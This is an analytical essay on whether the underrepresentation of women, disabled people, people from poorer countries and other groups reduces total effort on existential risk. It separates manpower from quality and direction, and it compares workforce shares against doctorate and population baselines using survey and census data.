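# Does underrepresentation reduce the effort devoted to preventing existential risks? The evidence

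## The claim that missing groups mean less work on existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, covers some outcomes in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" means a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Some authors set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population. The risks usually cited are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

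Scientists have warned of such dangers since the first atomic bombs, but research under the name "existential risk" is recent. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2020), a history of the field, dates its beginning to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, opened in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed in 2012. The literature is still small. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open catalogue of scholarly works for existential risk or global catastrophic risk and found about 10 documents a year around 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. This count is rough because it includes papers that mention the terms only in passing and misses most research on nuclear war, which predates the terms, and much technical work on AI safety, which appears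 on web forums rather than in journals.

Many of the field's people and much of its money come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Its members compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and many concluded that existential risk does well on all three. Beard and Torres thought that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants of one foundation, Open Philanthropy, as of December 2021: $196 million for risks from AI (some of it unrelated to existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. They also noted that most of the field was based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. A field with so few donors and locations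 may well recruit from a narrow pool, and several authors think this makes humanity less safe.

### The case for including everyone

*We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) makes the claim most plainly. The chapter is mainly about disability. It opens with a school drama class in which Wells-Jensen, who is blind, watched teams of students improvise a house fire with a blind companion in the room. In every scene the others rescued the blind character, who never did anything about the fire, although a person used to moving without sight might be the best guide through a dark house full of smoke. Wells-Jensen and Beard think that societies treat disabled people the same way. They put the number of disabled people at around 1.6 billion, a fifth of humanity, and report that disabled candidates earn only 2% of PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They then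 extend the argument to people of colour, religious minorities, Indigenous peoples, women, poor people, people from the Global South, LGBTQ+ people, military veterans and migrants, who they write are often missing from laboratories, board rooms and government buildings.

They argue that exclusion endangers everyone by "eliminating sources of insight, support, and hard work". They present inclusion as practical as well as a moral duty, because having more people work on humanity's problems creates more chances to find solutions and carry them out.

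The chapter's historical cases support this unevenly. Alan Turing warned on the radio in 1951 that machines might one day outthink people. He died in 1954, after a burglary at his flat led the police to take an interest in his homosexuality, and so plainly lost years in which he could have worked. Rachel Carson faced great obstacles as a single woman with cancer but still published her work on pesticides. The chapter also names Eugene Rabinowitch, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat, whom the authorities kept away from much of the Manhattan Project because they were European refugees. But the project was building the bomb, so being kept away from it didn't reduce their work on nuclear safety, to which all three later made important contributions.

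### What counts as effort

"Insight, support, and hard work" are different things, and changing who does the work could increase one without affecting the others.

Hard work corresponds to manpower, which is the number of people working to reduce a risk multiplied by the hours each gives to it. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time, so ten people working half time make five FTE.

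Support is closest to motivation, the will to reduce a risk. This can be a person's readiness to work on the risk, or the readiness of the public and its leaders to act. Motivation and manpower often differ. A graduate who wants to work on pandemic prevention but cannot find a job has motivation but adds no manpower. A parliament that votes for a vaccine stockpile shows motivation even if the number of specialists stays the same.

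Insight belongs to the quality of the work, meaning how much risk an hour of it removes. Direction is a further matter: which risks, and which remedies, the hours go to. A rough formula may help here. Let M be total manpower in hours, s₁, s₂ and so on the shares of it that go to each problem, and q₁, q₂ and so on the amount of risk that an hour on each problem removes. Then

total risk removed ≈ M × (s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …)

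This formula ignores diminishing returns and treats risks as if they could be added up, so nobody should put numbers into it. It does show which term each argument concerns. Better ideas raise the q's, and a shift of attention from AI to collapsing ecosystems changes the s's. The claim that underrepresentation reduces the amount of work is about M, which can stay the same while everything inside the brackets improves.

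The formula does not include fairness, which concerns whether people have an equal chance to do the work, or democratic legitimacy, which concerns whether the people affected by a decision have a say in it. Someone could reasonably hold that either is reason enough to open up the field, even if doing so reduced no risk.

### Ideas and legitimacy in the other appeals

Most other calls for a more diverse field concern quality, direction or legitimacy. An essay on women in the field, published by HuffPost in 2016, starts from a 2010 study in the journal *Science* in which groups with more women scored higher on a measure of collective intelligence. The essay reports finding 3 women in a random sample of 40 members of a Facebook group on existential risk. It calls the shortage of female scholars an "existential emergency", arguing that the groups working on these risks were probably less intelligent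 than they could be. Membership of a Facebook group is weak evidence about who works in the field. More importantly, the argument is about how intelligent the groups are, not how much work they do, and it would apply equally if each woman who joined replaced a man.

Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biology), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act maximises the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future often matter most). Few people hold all three views, and Cremer and Kemp think it dangerous for such a small minority to have so much influence over which risks humanity runs. They want the field to include a wider range of thinkers and to have citizens' assemblies examine its proposals. They expect these changes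 to improve judgements and block extreme measures such as mass surveillance. Their objection to what the field does, and on whose authority, does not depend on the field doing too little, and they describe it as growing quickly.

*Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) bears a little more directly on effort. Eighteen researchers signed it after a workshop in May 2023. They call for greater geographic, socio-economic, cultural, gender, racial and ability diversity, mostly because evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the field should use a range of methods, and because nobody can be certain which moral theory is right. One of their other reasons concerns motivation. They argue that much of the work of reducing these risks is political, and that a broad coalition gives it a better political base. They also admit that a pluralistic community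 takes time, money and energy that people could use for other purposes. In the short run, it might therefore reduce the hours spent on the risks themselves.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, complained that the statement's signatories wanted variety of identity and not variety of opinion. A group can have one without the other. But since an hour of work counts the same whatever the worker believes, opinions change the amount of work only if they affect who joins or how long people stay.

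A few authors suggest that narrowness slows the field's growth. Jehn and colleagues remark that a diverse field is generally more inviting to others. CSER reports that a study by SJ Beard and the consultant Suzy Levy identified a risk that exclusion is limiting the growth of the work as well as its creativity. Beard and Torres argue that most people who learn that the aim is to fill the galaxy with posthumans will find the field absurd, which limits its chances to cooperate with wider communities. That seems plausible, but the effect comes from the field's outlook rather than its demography. A field drawn evenly from every country and class would put outsiders off just as much if all its members were total utilitarians.

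### Five premises

To get from "few people from this group work on existential risk" to "humanity does less work on existential risk", one needs all of the following:

1. The group is scarce against a relevant baseline.
2. The missing people could do the work.
3. They would want to.
4. Something removable keeps them out.
5. Their arrival would add effort and not merely replace others.

The baseline in premise 1 is the comparison population, such as all adults, all graduates or everyone with a PhD in computer science. A group is underrepresented only relative to a stated baseline. By the figures in Wells-Jensen and Beard's chapter, a research group in which 2% of the staff are disabled falls far short of the disabled share of humanity, which is a fifth, but matches the disabled share of new science PhDs. Both comparisons are correct, but they point to different remedies, because in the second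 case the loss happened years earlier, in schools and universities. A marginalised group also need not be scarce. The same chapter cites an informal survey of a blog's readers, many of them close to the existential risk community, which found unusually high rates of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression and anxiety.

Premise 2 can hold now or only in the long run. An engineer in Lagos may be able to start work next month. A gifted child who never went to school could have done the work if she had been educated, but better recruitment will not make up for the schooling she missed.

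Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because people are absent from the field whether they were kept out or preferred to work on something else. The difference affects what removing a barrier would achieve. Paying interns should bring in people who stay away because they cannot afford an unpaid internship. It will not bring in those who think malaria or policing is more urgent, though an argument for prioritizing existential risk might.

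Premise 5 fails when a new entrant takes a place that someone else would have filled, which is called displacement. How often this happens depends on the binding constraint, the input that limits the size of the field. That input may be able applicants, money, or experienced people to supervise newcomers.

Suppose a field has 100 full-time posts, held by 75 men and 25 women, and its donors will fund no more than 100. Its organisations rewrite their job advertisements, start to offer childcare and find many excellent women. Five years later, the staff consists of 50 men and 50 women. Hiring has become fairer and the research may have improved, but the field still has 100 full-time staff, and the 25 men who would otherwise have had those jobs work elsewhere. If the donors had instead funded 50 more posts, and women had filled them all without anyone leaving, the split would also have been even,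 but the field would have had 50% more staff. We therefore can't tell from the percentage of women alone whether the workforce has grown.

Wells-Jensen and Beard offer the most support for premises 1 and 4, citing the exclusion of disabled people from schools and jobs. They support premise 2 with examples of what disabled people do well. They largely take premises 3 and 5 for granted. Their remark that more people means more chances of a solution is reasonable, but it assumes that more people are already working on the problem.

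The premises can also be partly true, in which case the fractions multiply. If 1,000 people are missing, and half of them could do the work, half of those would want to, half of those would come once the barrier fell, and half of those who came were additional, the field would gain about 62 people. That would still be worth having in such a small field, but it is far fewer than 1,000.

### The separate argument about decision-makers

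Wells-Jensen and Beard name board rooms and government buildings as well as laboratories, which introduces a different argument. People from a few groups hold most of the positions that control weapons, budgets and regulation. If people from other groups would do more in those positions to prevent catastrophe, then the current selection of leaders reduces the effort put into prevention.

Displacement doesn't weaken this argument. A cabinet has a fixed number of seats, so every newcomer replaces somebody, and that replacement is what is supposed to help. But the argument depends on the newcomers choosing differently from the people they replace, and on their institutions letting them. The claim about manpower doesn't depend on such a difference, because an additional engineer who thinks exactly like her colleagues still adds her hours.

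Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence for this claim. They report that public support is low for using nuclear weapons and high for action against climate catastrophe, and that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments, though they warn that such surveys are hard to interpret. They also cite research that links women's suffrage to a lower likelihood of violent conflict. Most of this evidence compares citizens with governments, so it is better evidence for giving voters more say than for choosing ministers from different backgrounds.

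### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test of the manpower claim would measure the total hours worked on existential risk, and treat the make-up of the workforce as a means of changing that total. It would also need a barrier to be removed in some places but not others, preferably at random. For example, a funder might randomly choose half the universities on a list and offer paid fellowships there to students from poorer families.

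Comparing the two sets of universities afterwards would mislead. If a fellow from the first set takes a post that would have gone to a graduate from the second, the first set gains a worker and the second loses one. The difference between them is then two, although the field has gained no one. The researchers would have to follow the people who lost out as well as those who got in, or compare whole labour markets that share few jobs. They would also need several years, because someone who joins and leaves after six months contributes little.

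Motivation needs to be measured differently. For individuals, researchers could count applications and hours offered, including those from people nobody hires. For the public and its leaders, they could look at budgets, votes and treaties. None of the advocates' works discussed here includes either kind of test.

Any such test would also have to define in advance who counts as working on existential risk. Jehn and colleagues could find only documents that use the field's own terms. An arms-control expert who started writing "existential risk" in her abstracts would count as new to the field under that method, even though her work and hours had not changed.

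## Who works on existential risk, and compared with whom

Testing premise 1, that a group is scarce against a relevant baseline, requires knowing the group's share of the field and its share of the baseline. Governments and professional bodies publish plenty of baseline figures. The group's share of the field is harder to get because the field has no agreed boundary and no register of members. The available figures describe populations that only partly overlap with the field, such as effective altruists, people who publish on catastrophic risk and people who work in AI generally.

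### Members of the effective altruism movement

The EA Survey, which has run every year or two since 2014, is the largest source of data on the effective altruism movement. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three-quarters of respondents identified as white and 10.3% as Asian. The average age of respondents was 32.

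Men's share of respondents fell from 75.9% in 2014 to 67.9% in 2018 and has stayed between 66% and 71% since. Women's share peaked at 29.8% in 2018. Racial diversity has grown more steadily, as the share of white respondents fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75% in 2024.

Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement, because nobody knows its true make-up. The survey's organisers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to answer. Turnout also varies a lot. The number of women who stated their gender in the survey fell by 47%, from 950 in 2022 to 504 in 2024, and the number of men fell by 39%. It is more likely that many people didn't fill in the form than that the movement lost nearly half its women in two years. A small change in who responds could move the percentages by a few points.

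A bigger problem is that many effective altruists don't work on existential risk. Many care most about global poverty or farm animals, and only 28.7% of respondents said that their main way of doing good was to work full time on a cause of any kind. Almost as many mainly gave money. Men were more likely than women to choose research, or a well-paid job that lets them donate, as their career strategy, while women more often chose communication or building organisations and communities. If the same pattern holds among those who work on existential risk, women do less than 26% of the research and more than 26% of the work that keeps the organisations running. Both kinds of work are part of the field's manpower, so counting only researchers would miss much of what the women do.

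### People who work on AI

A much more lopsided figure comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and men outnumbered women by roughly nine to one, which means only about a dozen were women. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around five percentage points, and these researchers were volunteers. The survey is also more than two years old, and the field has changed since. In summer 2024, women already made up about 28% of applicants to MATS, a large research fellowship that trains people for AI safety work. The nine-to-one ratio is best treated as a rough picture of the field in early 2024.

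Data on AI research as a whole are newer and cover far more people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, uses records from the company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors from their papers, data and models. In 2025, women made up 27.7% of these authors and inventors in the United States and 27.4% in the United Kingdom. Across the 21 countries covered, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and in almost every country it had stayed flat since 2010. The data do not include China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

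The World Economic Forum (2025) reported a rise in a different measure, women's share of the LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills, from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. Adding a skill to a profile takes less effort than publishing a paper or filing a patent, so both trends could be real. Women may be moving into applied AI work faster than into research.

Women's share of AI jobs varies widely by role, according to LinkedIn's data. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that women made up 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other occupations. Women took about half of the data-labelling jobs, which have a median pay of $51,000. But men took 82% of the jobs with the title "member of technical staff", which is common in AI laboratories and has a median listed pay of $223,000. LinkedIn also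 looked at roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere, but only 13% of executive posts in the AI industry, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026).

The technical staff are probably the closest comparison for alignment researchers, since many safety researchers at AI companies have technical staff jobs. Women made up only 18% of technical hires, but that is almost twice their share in the alignment survey.

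### Nuclear, biological and climate risks

For the other risks, the best evidence about who works in the field comes from authorship. Jehn and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from first names and found that about 75% of authors in the catastrophic risk literature were men. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. The imbalance was greatest in research on food security and resilience after a catastrophe, where about 85% of authors were men. Only the papers on pandemics and on biotechnology had close to equal numbers of men and women. The program misclassifies some individuals and has no category for non-binary people, but these errors are unlikely to produce a gap this large.

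Women may be underrepresented in the pandemic papers even though the numbers of male and female authors are nearly equal. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, counts everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. In its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*, women earned 77.4% of the 2024 doctorates in epidemiology and 54.9% of those in virology. If pandemic research drew only on epidemiologists, an even split among its authors would leave women at about two-thirds of their expected share, but if it drew only on virologists, an even split would be about right.

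The share of women varies similarly across climate research. Women earned 54.4% of doctorates in climatology and atmospheric chemistry and physics, but 36.7% of those in general atmospheric science and meteorology. The first figure is uncertain because only 57 people received such a degree that year. In the catastrophic risk literature, climate papers had a less even split between women and men than pandemic papers did.

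Nuclear war did not form a separate cluster in the literature that Jehn and colleagues mapped, so their study gives no gender ratio for it. The people who work on it come from different disciplines. Women earned 21% of doctorates in nuclear engineering and 38.2% of those in international relations and national security. A nuclear policy institute probably employs people from both fields, so a staff that was 30% women would have a higher share of women than nuclear engineering but a lower share than security studies.

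These doctorates indicate who could be hired, at least in the United States, but not who works in arms control or biosecurity today.

### Countries

Existential risk researchers differ most starkly from humanity as a whole in where they live. About 60% of the publications that Jehn and colleagues examined came from authors based in the United States or Britain, which together have about 5% of the world's population. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a good deal, and few authors live outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

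The EA Survey shows a similar but weaker pattern. In 2024, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, and half of those were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Within the richer countries, respondents were fairly scattered, more so than one would guess from the field's best-known institutes. London had the most of any city, with 6.7%, and the San Francisco Bay Area had 5.7%.

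The United States and the United Kingdom look less overrepresented when the baseline is people who already do AI research. They account for about 49% of AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries for which the Stanford HAI report gives numbers, so their 60% share of the catastrophic risk literature is only about 1.2 times what one would expect. Adding China would lower the 49% and make the two countries look more overrepresented, though by how much is unclear.

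A lack of trained researchers can't fully explain the underrepresentation, at least for AI. India has about 50,000 of these AI authors and inventors, second only to the United States. India and Brazil together make up 12% of the 21-country total, which is more than the share of EA Survey respondents from all low- and middle-income countries combined. Jehn and colleagues suggest that another part of the explanation is that most organisations focused on these risks are in the United States or Britain, which makes it difficult for people elsewhere to start.

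Figures on where people work also may not show where they come from. A table of university affiliations counts a Kenyan researcher at Cambridge as British. In the EA Survey, 34.1% of respondents living in the United Kingdom and 12.4% of those in the United States came from another country. The pool of American computer scientists is even more international. According to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, 57.7% of people who earned US doctorates in computer and information science in 2024 held temporary visas. For these researchers, the barrier to a job in the field may be the need for a work permit rather than a lack of training.

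### Class

There is much less data on class background. The published demographic results of the EA Survey cover age, employment, politics and diet, but not parents' income, education or jobs. When a reader asked for questions on income and financial security, the organisers agreed these would be interesting to include. The answers would show who has money now, but not who grew up with it. They would still be useful for judging who can afford an unpaid internship.

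The closest measure in the survey is a question about universities. Of the 1,652 respondents who named at least one, almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard.

University rank is a poor measure of class, so this figure is weak evidence that effective altruists come from rich families, though many of them may. By this measure, a bus driver's daughter who won a scholarship to Oxford counts as more elite than a banker's son who went to a small college. The figure also partly reflects the movement's greater effort to recruit at highly ranked universities. And because a top university changes a person's prospects, attending one is a better indicator of their future class than of their family background.

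What parents did for a living, how far they went in school and what they earned would all be better measures. For parents' education there is at least a good baseline. NCSES's *Highest educational attainment of either parent of research doctorate recipients* covers everyone who earned a US doctorate in 2024 and reported the education of at least one parent:

| Highest education of either parent | Share of new doctorate holders |
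|---|---|
| High school or less | 15.8% |
| Some college | 13.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 27.2% |
| Master's degree | 23.6% |
| Professional doctorate, such as medicine or law | 8.3% |
| Research doctorate | 11.9% |

Almost 44% of new doctorate holders had a parent with a postgraduate degree, and nearly one in eight had a parent with a research doctorate. Fewer than one in twenty American adults has a research doctorate. The comparison is not exact, because a third of the graduates were on temporary visas and their parents mostly studied outside the United States, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

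An organisation that hired doctorate holders at random would thus have staff from unusually educated families, even without any bias of its own. About one in six of its employees would have parents who never went beyond high school. If a survey of existential risk researchers found only one in twenty, that would suggest a further loss of people from such families after the doctorate. NCSES's *Educational attainment of research doctorate recipients' parents* gives the figures separately for broad subjects, so researchers could also be compared with doctorate holders in their own subject. A question about parents' education in the next EA Survey would make these comparisons much easier.

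### One group, five baselines

There are enough data on women to show how much the baseline, or comparison population, matters. The usual measure is the representation ratio, a group's share of the field divided by its share of the baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means the group is half as common in the field as in the baseline.

The table below gives this ratio for EA Survey respondents, authors who write about catastrophic risk, and the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024. The figure for computer science comes from the Computing Research Association's latest survey of departments in the United States and Canada, in which women earned 414 of the 1,757 doctorates whose recipients' gender was known.

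| Baseline | Women's share of baseline | EA Survey (26.3% women) | Catastrophic risk authors (about 25%) | Alignment researchers (about 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| New US doctorates, all subjects | 48.6% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AI authors and inventors, US | 27.7% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| New computer science doctorates, US and Canada | 23.6% | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
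| New US doctorates in AI | 17.3% | 1.52 | 1.45 | 0.58 |

Women are half as common among EA Survey respondents as among adults, but slightly more common than among new computer science PhDs. The same is true of people who publish on catastrophic risk. In a survey of alignment researchers, however, women were scarce by either comparison. They were scarce even compared with new AI PhDs, although that baseline is small, with 51 women among 295 graduates. Unless the survey badly undercounted women, something besides the shortage of women in computer science was reducing their numbers.

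Each baseline depends on an assumption about where people drop out. Comparing the field with all adults counts every loss since birth, including girls who gave up mathematics at twelve and women who never heard of existential risk. This is the right comparison for estimating how much talent humanity wastes, but a bad way to judge an employer, because employers cannot hire people whom schools failed to teach.

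Graduates are the natural baseline if the work needs a higher education but no particular subject. The table uses doctorate holders in all subjects to represent graduates. Using people with bachelor's degrees instead would make the ratios slightly lower, since women earn most of those degrees in the United States. For AI jobs, at least, a degree is close to a requirement in practice. CIO Dive reported LinkedIn's finding that 91% of these jobs went to people with a bachelor's degree or higher. For women, changing the baseline from adults to doctorate holders changes almost nothing, so their underrepresentation in this work arises when people choose a subject rather than on the way to an advanced degree. The reverse would be true for people from poor families, because so many of them drop out before university.

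Computer science PhDs are a fair baseline only for technical work, and even there a PhD is a demanding standard. Only 42% of the American AI authors and inventors in the Stanford HAI data have one, and 34% stopped at a master's degree. This baseline also leaves out the underrepresentation of women that arose before the doctorate, and the CRA's figures suggest that most of it arose before people applied. Among domestic applicants to computing doctorates whose gender was known, 27% were women, and women received 30% of the offers, so admissions decisions do not seem to reduce women's share.

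Most of the field is a mixture, so it needs a mixed baseline. Suppose that half of an organisation's researchers are computer scientists, a fifth are philosophers, and the rest are split evenly between security studies and epidemiology. Using women's shares of 2024 doctorates in those subjects, which are 23.8%, 36.5%, 38.2% and 77.4%, the expected share of women is

0.5 × 23.8% + 0.2 × 36.5% + 0.15 × 38.2% + 0.15 × 77.4% ≈ 36.5%

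If a quarter of its researchers were women, the organisation would have a ratio of 0.68. The mix of fields used here is invented, but a similar mix would be a more realistic baseline for research on catastrophic risk in general than computer science alone. The authors in the table probably appear to be at parity largely because the baseline doesn't fit them.

### Race and disability

Race is harder to compare this way. The EA Survey's racial categories come mainly from the United States, but about two-thirds of its respondents live elsewhere, many of them in European countries with large white majorities. Among American residents who earned computer science doctorates in the CRA data, 57.9% were white, 30.9% Asian, 4.8% Hispanic and 2.6% Black. Half of the doctorates went to people from abroad, whose race the CRA does not record. Comparing these percentages with the EA Survey's figure of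 75% white means comparing people from different countries as well as different professions.

The CRA data do show how small some pools are, since that 2.6% is 14 people. Even if every Black resident who earned a computer science doctorate at the surveyed departments had gone into AI safety, the field would have gained only those 14 researchers that year. A much larger increase would have to come from people with other degrees, people from other countries or changes much earlier in education.

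For disability, the definition matters even more than the baseline. Wells-Jensen and Beard put disabled people's share of science PhDs at 2%. This is close to the share of doctoral students with disability accommodations in the CRA survey, which was 1.9% in the minority of departments that supplied data. But NCSES reports that 14.7% of the people who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2024 had at least one functional limitation. Many people with a limitation never ask for an accommodation, and some would not call themselves disabled. Disabled people make up a fifth of humanity, so the 2% figure gives a ratio of 0.1 and the 14.7% figure gives a ratio of about 0.7. Neither ratio is quite right, because the global estimate of disability includes many old people, while most new PhDs are around thirty.

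### How many people are missing

The baseline also limits how many researchers better representation could add. Suppose a field has 900 men and 100 women working on alignment, and more women join while all the men stay. The field would need 800 more women to match the adult population, about 178 more to match new computer science PhDs, and 88 more to match new AI PhDs.

The field would therefore grow by 80% on the first baseline and by 9% on the last. Only the smaller figure is limited to women who already have the training and whom a change in recruitment might bring in fairly soon. If a quarter of a field's researchers are already women, no women are missing on the computer science baseline, but 500 are missing for every 1,000 current researchers on the baseline of all adults.

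## What people in the field report about exclusion and leaving

Headcounts can't test premise 4, that a removable barrier keeps people out, because a field that drives women away can have the same share of women as one that few women want to join. Testing it requires asking people what happened to them and tracking who stays. Hardly anyone has done this for existential risk work specifically, so most of the evidence comes from the wider effective altruism movement.

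### Beard and Levy's study

The main exception is *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, by Beard and Levy. Beard also co-wrote the chapter with Wells-Jensen, so Beard was not neutral on the question.

Beard and Levy began with a short online survey. CSER's public invitation, *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022), described five optional questions that would take at most ten minutes. Anyone could answer, and CSER wanted to hear from people who considered themselves part of the community as well as outsiders who knew something about it or felt that it had excluded them. Respondents could volunteer for a longer interview. Beard and Levy held about a dozen interviews, some of them at CSER. Together, the survey and interviews covered researchers, operational staff, and people from advocacy, support and funding bodies.

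Participants described many different experiences of marginalisation. The most concrete ones in the summary, *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, concern funding. Some interviewees struggled to get it, and some were becoming unwilling to ask certain funders for it. Beard and Levy think that such people may lose contacts as well as income, or take on less ambitious work. They also found that few people in the field felt confident about handling diversity questions, and that the field was struggling with "high profile unfolding events". The survey opened in a turbulent period. Wise (2025), in *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA*, lists three scandals from that winter: the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism; Bostrom's statement about a racist email he had written in the 1990s; and press reports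 of sexual misconduct. People might have answered differently a year earlier.

The interviewees also suggested that exclusion may be limiting the field's growth. They are in a much worse position to know this than to report their own experiences. Someone who says she stopped applying to a foundation very probably did, but she can't easily know how large the field would be if nobody had felt as she did.

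Suppose an interviewee wants to work full time on pandemic risk but won't approach the one foundation that would pay for it. She keeps her teaching job and does the research one day a week, contributing 0.2 full-time equivalents (FTE) instead of 1. If the foundation has no other good applicant, the field loses 0.8 FTE. If it funds the next applicant on its list, who would otherwise have worked on something else, the field gains 0.2 FTE, because the two of them contribute 1.2. Her interview would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from it whether the field lost or gained effort.

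Beard and Levy's study also can't show how common exclusion is in the field, because they invited people who felt excluded. Even if they had picked their dozen interviewees at random and half had described being excluded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths. Estimating the hours lost to exclusion would also require a comparison group, since many well-connected white men fail to get grants too.

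Beard and Levy wanted to open a conversation, not produce such an estimate. They made recommendations on representation, how people construct research, funding and leadership, respectful dialogue, and research culture. The funding recommendations are the most likely to affect how many people work in the field, because so few donors fund this work that someone who falls out with one can lose access to much of the available money. In response, CSER made inclusion a key goal of its 2024 conference. Its director said this was because people work more effectively when they seek out contrasting views, which is an argument about the quality of the work.

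### How satisfied the members are

The EA Survey reaches far more people. Its organisers, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ask people how satisfied they are with the movement and how likely they are to be involved in three years' time. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, compared men with everyone else, because too few non-binary people answered to analyse separately. The 2022 survey had 3,567 respondents, many more than the 2024 one, though in neither year did all of them answer these questions. The average answers were:

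| | Men | All others | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 2022 (1 to 10) | 7.31 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.24 |
| Satisfaction, 2024 (1 to 10) | 7.24 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.22 |
| Likelihood of staying, 2022 (1 to 7) | 5.48 | 5.26 | 5.41 | 5.43 |
| Likelihood of staying, 2024 (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 5.54 |

The gender gaps are small but statistically significant in both years, and they remain when the analysts control for age, engagement and other factors. In 2022 both gaps were a little over 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). A randomly chosen man would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen other respondent about 56% of the time. Engagement mattered more, with highly engaged respondents scoring 0.64 points above less engaged ones on likelihood of staying, about three times the gender gap.

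There is no significant gap between white and non-white respondents, but "non-white" combines groups that may have very different experiences. When a reader asked about this, Sleegers said that only 34 Black respondents had answered the 2022 question on satisfaction. An unusual number of them gave ratings at the high and low ends of the scale, which an average would hide, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

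In 2022, people who prioritised long-term causes, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, over causes such as global poverty were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to stay (0.29). In 2024, when the organisers looked at each cause separately, expectations of staying hardly varied between them. These results don't suggest that people in the movement who prioritise existential risk are unusually unhappy, but they don't show how the women among them feel.

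Conference surveys give similar results. In *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022*, Labenz, Li and Nathan (2023) analysed feedback from the movement's main conference series. Women and non-binary people rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for men, and the analysts found no significant difference by race. An earlier analysis by SEADS, a Swiss data science group within the movement, covered events from 2016 to 2020 and found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or age in measures such as feeling welcome.

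Such ratings depend on what people are used to. One attendee commented that she had given a conference full marks because nobody had been mean to her. She then went to a cryptocurrency conference where strangers invited her to their tables and drew her into conversation, and she decided the first event had deserved about three out of five.

The attendance figures in the same analysis may matter more than the ratings. People of colour made up 38% of applicants but 33% of attendees, so they were about 20% less likely than white applicants to attend the conference. Assessors could see applicants' names and countries of residence, but not their ethnicity. The organisers' best guess was that these applicants were newer to effective altruism. Distance and travel costs could also explain some of the gap, and a funder could remove those barriers without changing anybody's attitudes.

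### The people a survey of members misses

All these surveys reached people who had not left the field. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain.

A survey of people in a field can miss a gender gap in satisfaction because it leaves out those who quit or never joined. For example, if 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women who join a field would rate it 8 out of 10, and the rest would rate it 3, the men's average is 7.5 and the women's is 6.5. If everyone who would rate it 3 leaves within a year, a survey will then find an average of 8 for both, although three times as many women as men have left. Women who came to one introductory talk, felt out of place and never joined would be missing from that survey and from any survey of leavers.

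The gender gap among those who stay is therefore a poor estimate of the gap among everyone who tried the field, which could well be larger than 0.2 standard deviations. It could also be smaller, if unhappy men tend to leave while unhappy women stay because they think the work is important.

Julia Wise spent years handling complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the movement. Between 2017 and 2022 she interviewed women for four organisations with especially homogeneous staff, including former employees and interns, and women who had turned down job offers. Some said it was discouraging when colleagues took a woman researcher for a visitor or a member of the operations staff. The problem was worse if the operations staff were mostly women and the organisation treated them badly. Women who were badly outnumbered also felt that their mistakes would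 reflect on all women. Wise wanted to cover race too, but she recalls only about three people of colour working at the four organisations combined, and those she interviewed had little to add about race in particular.

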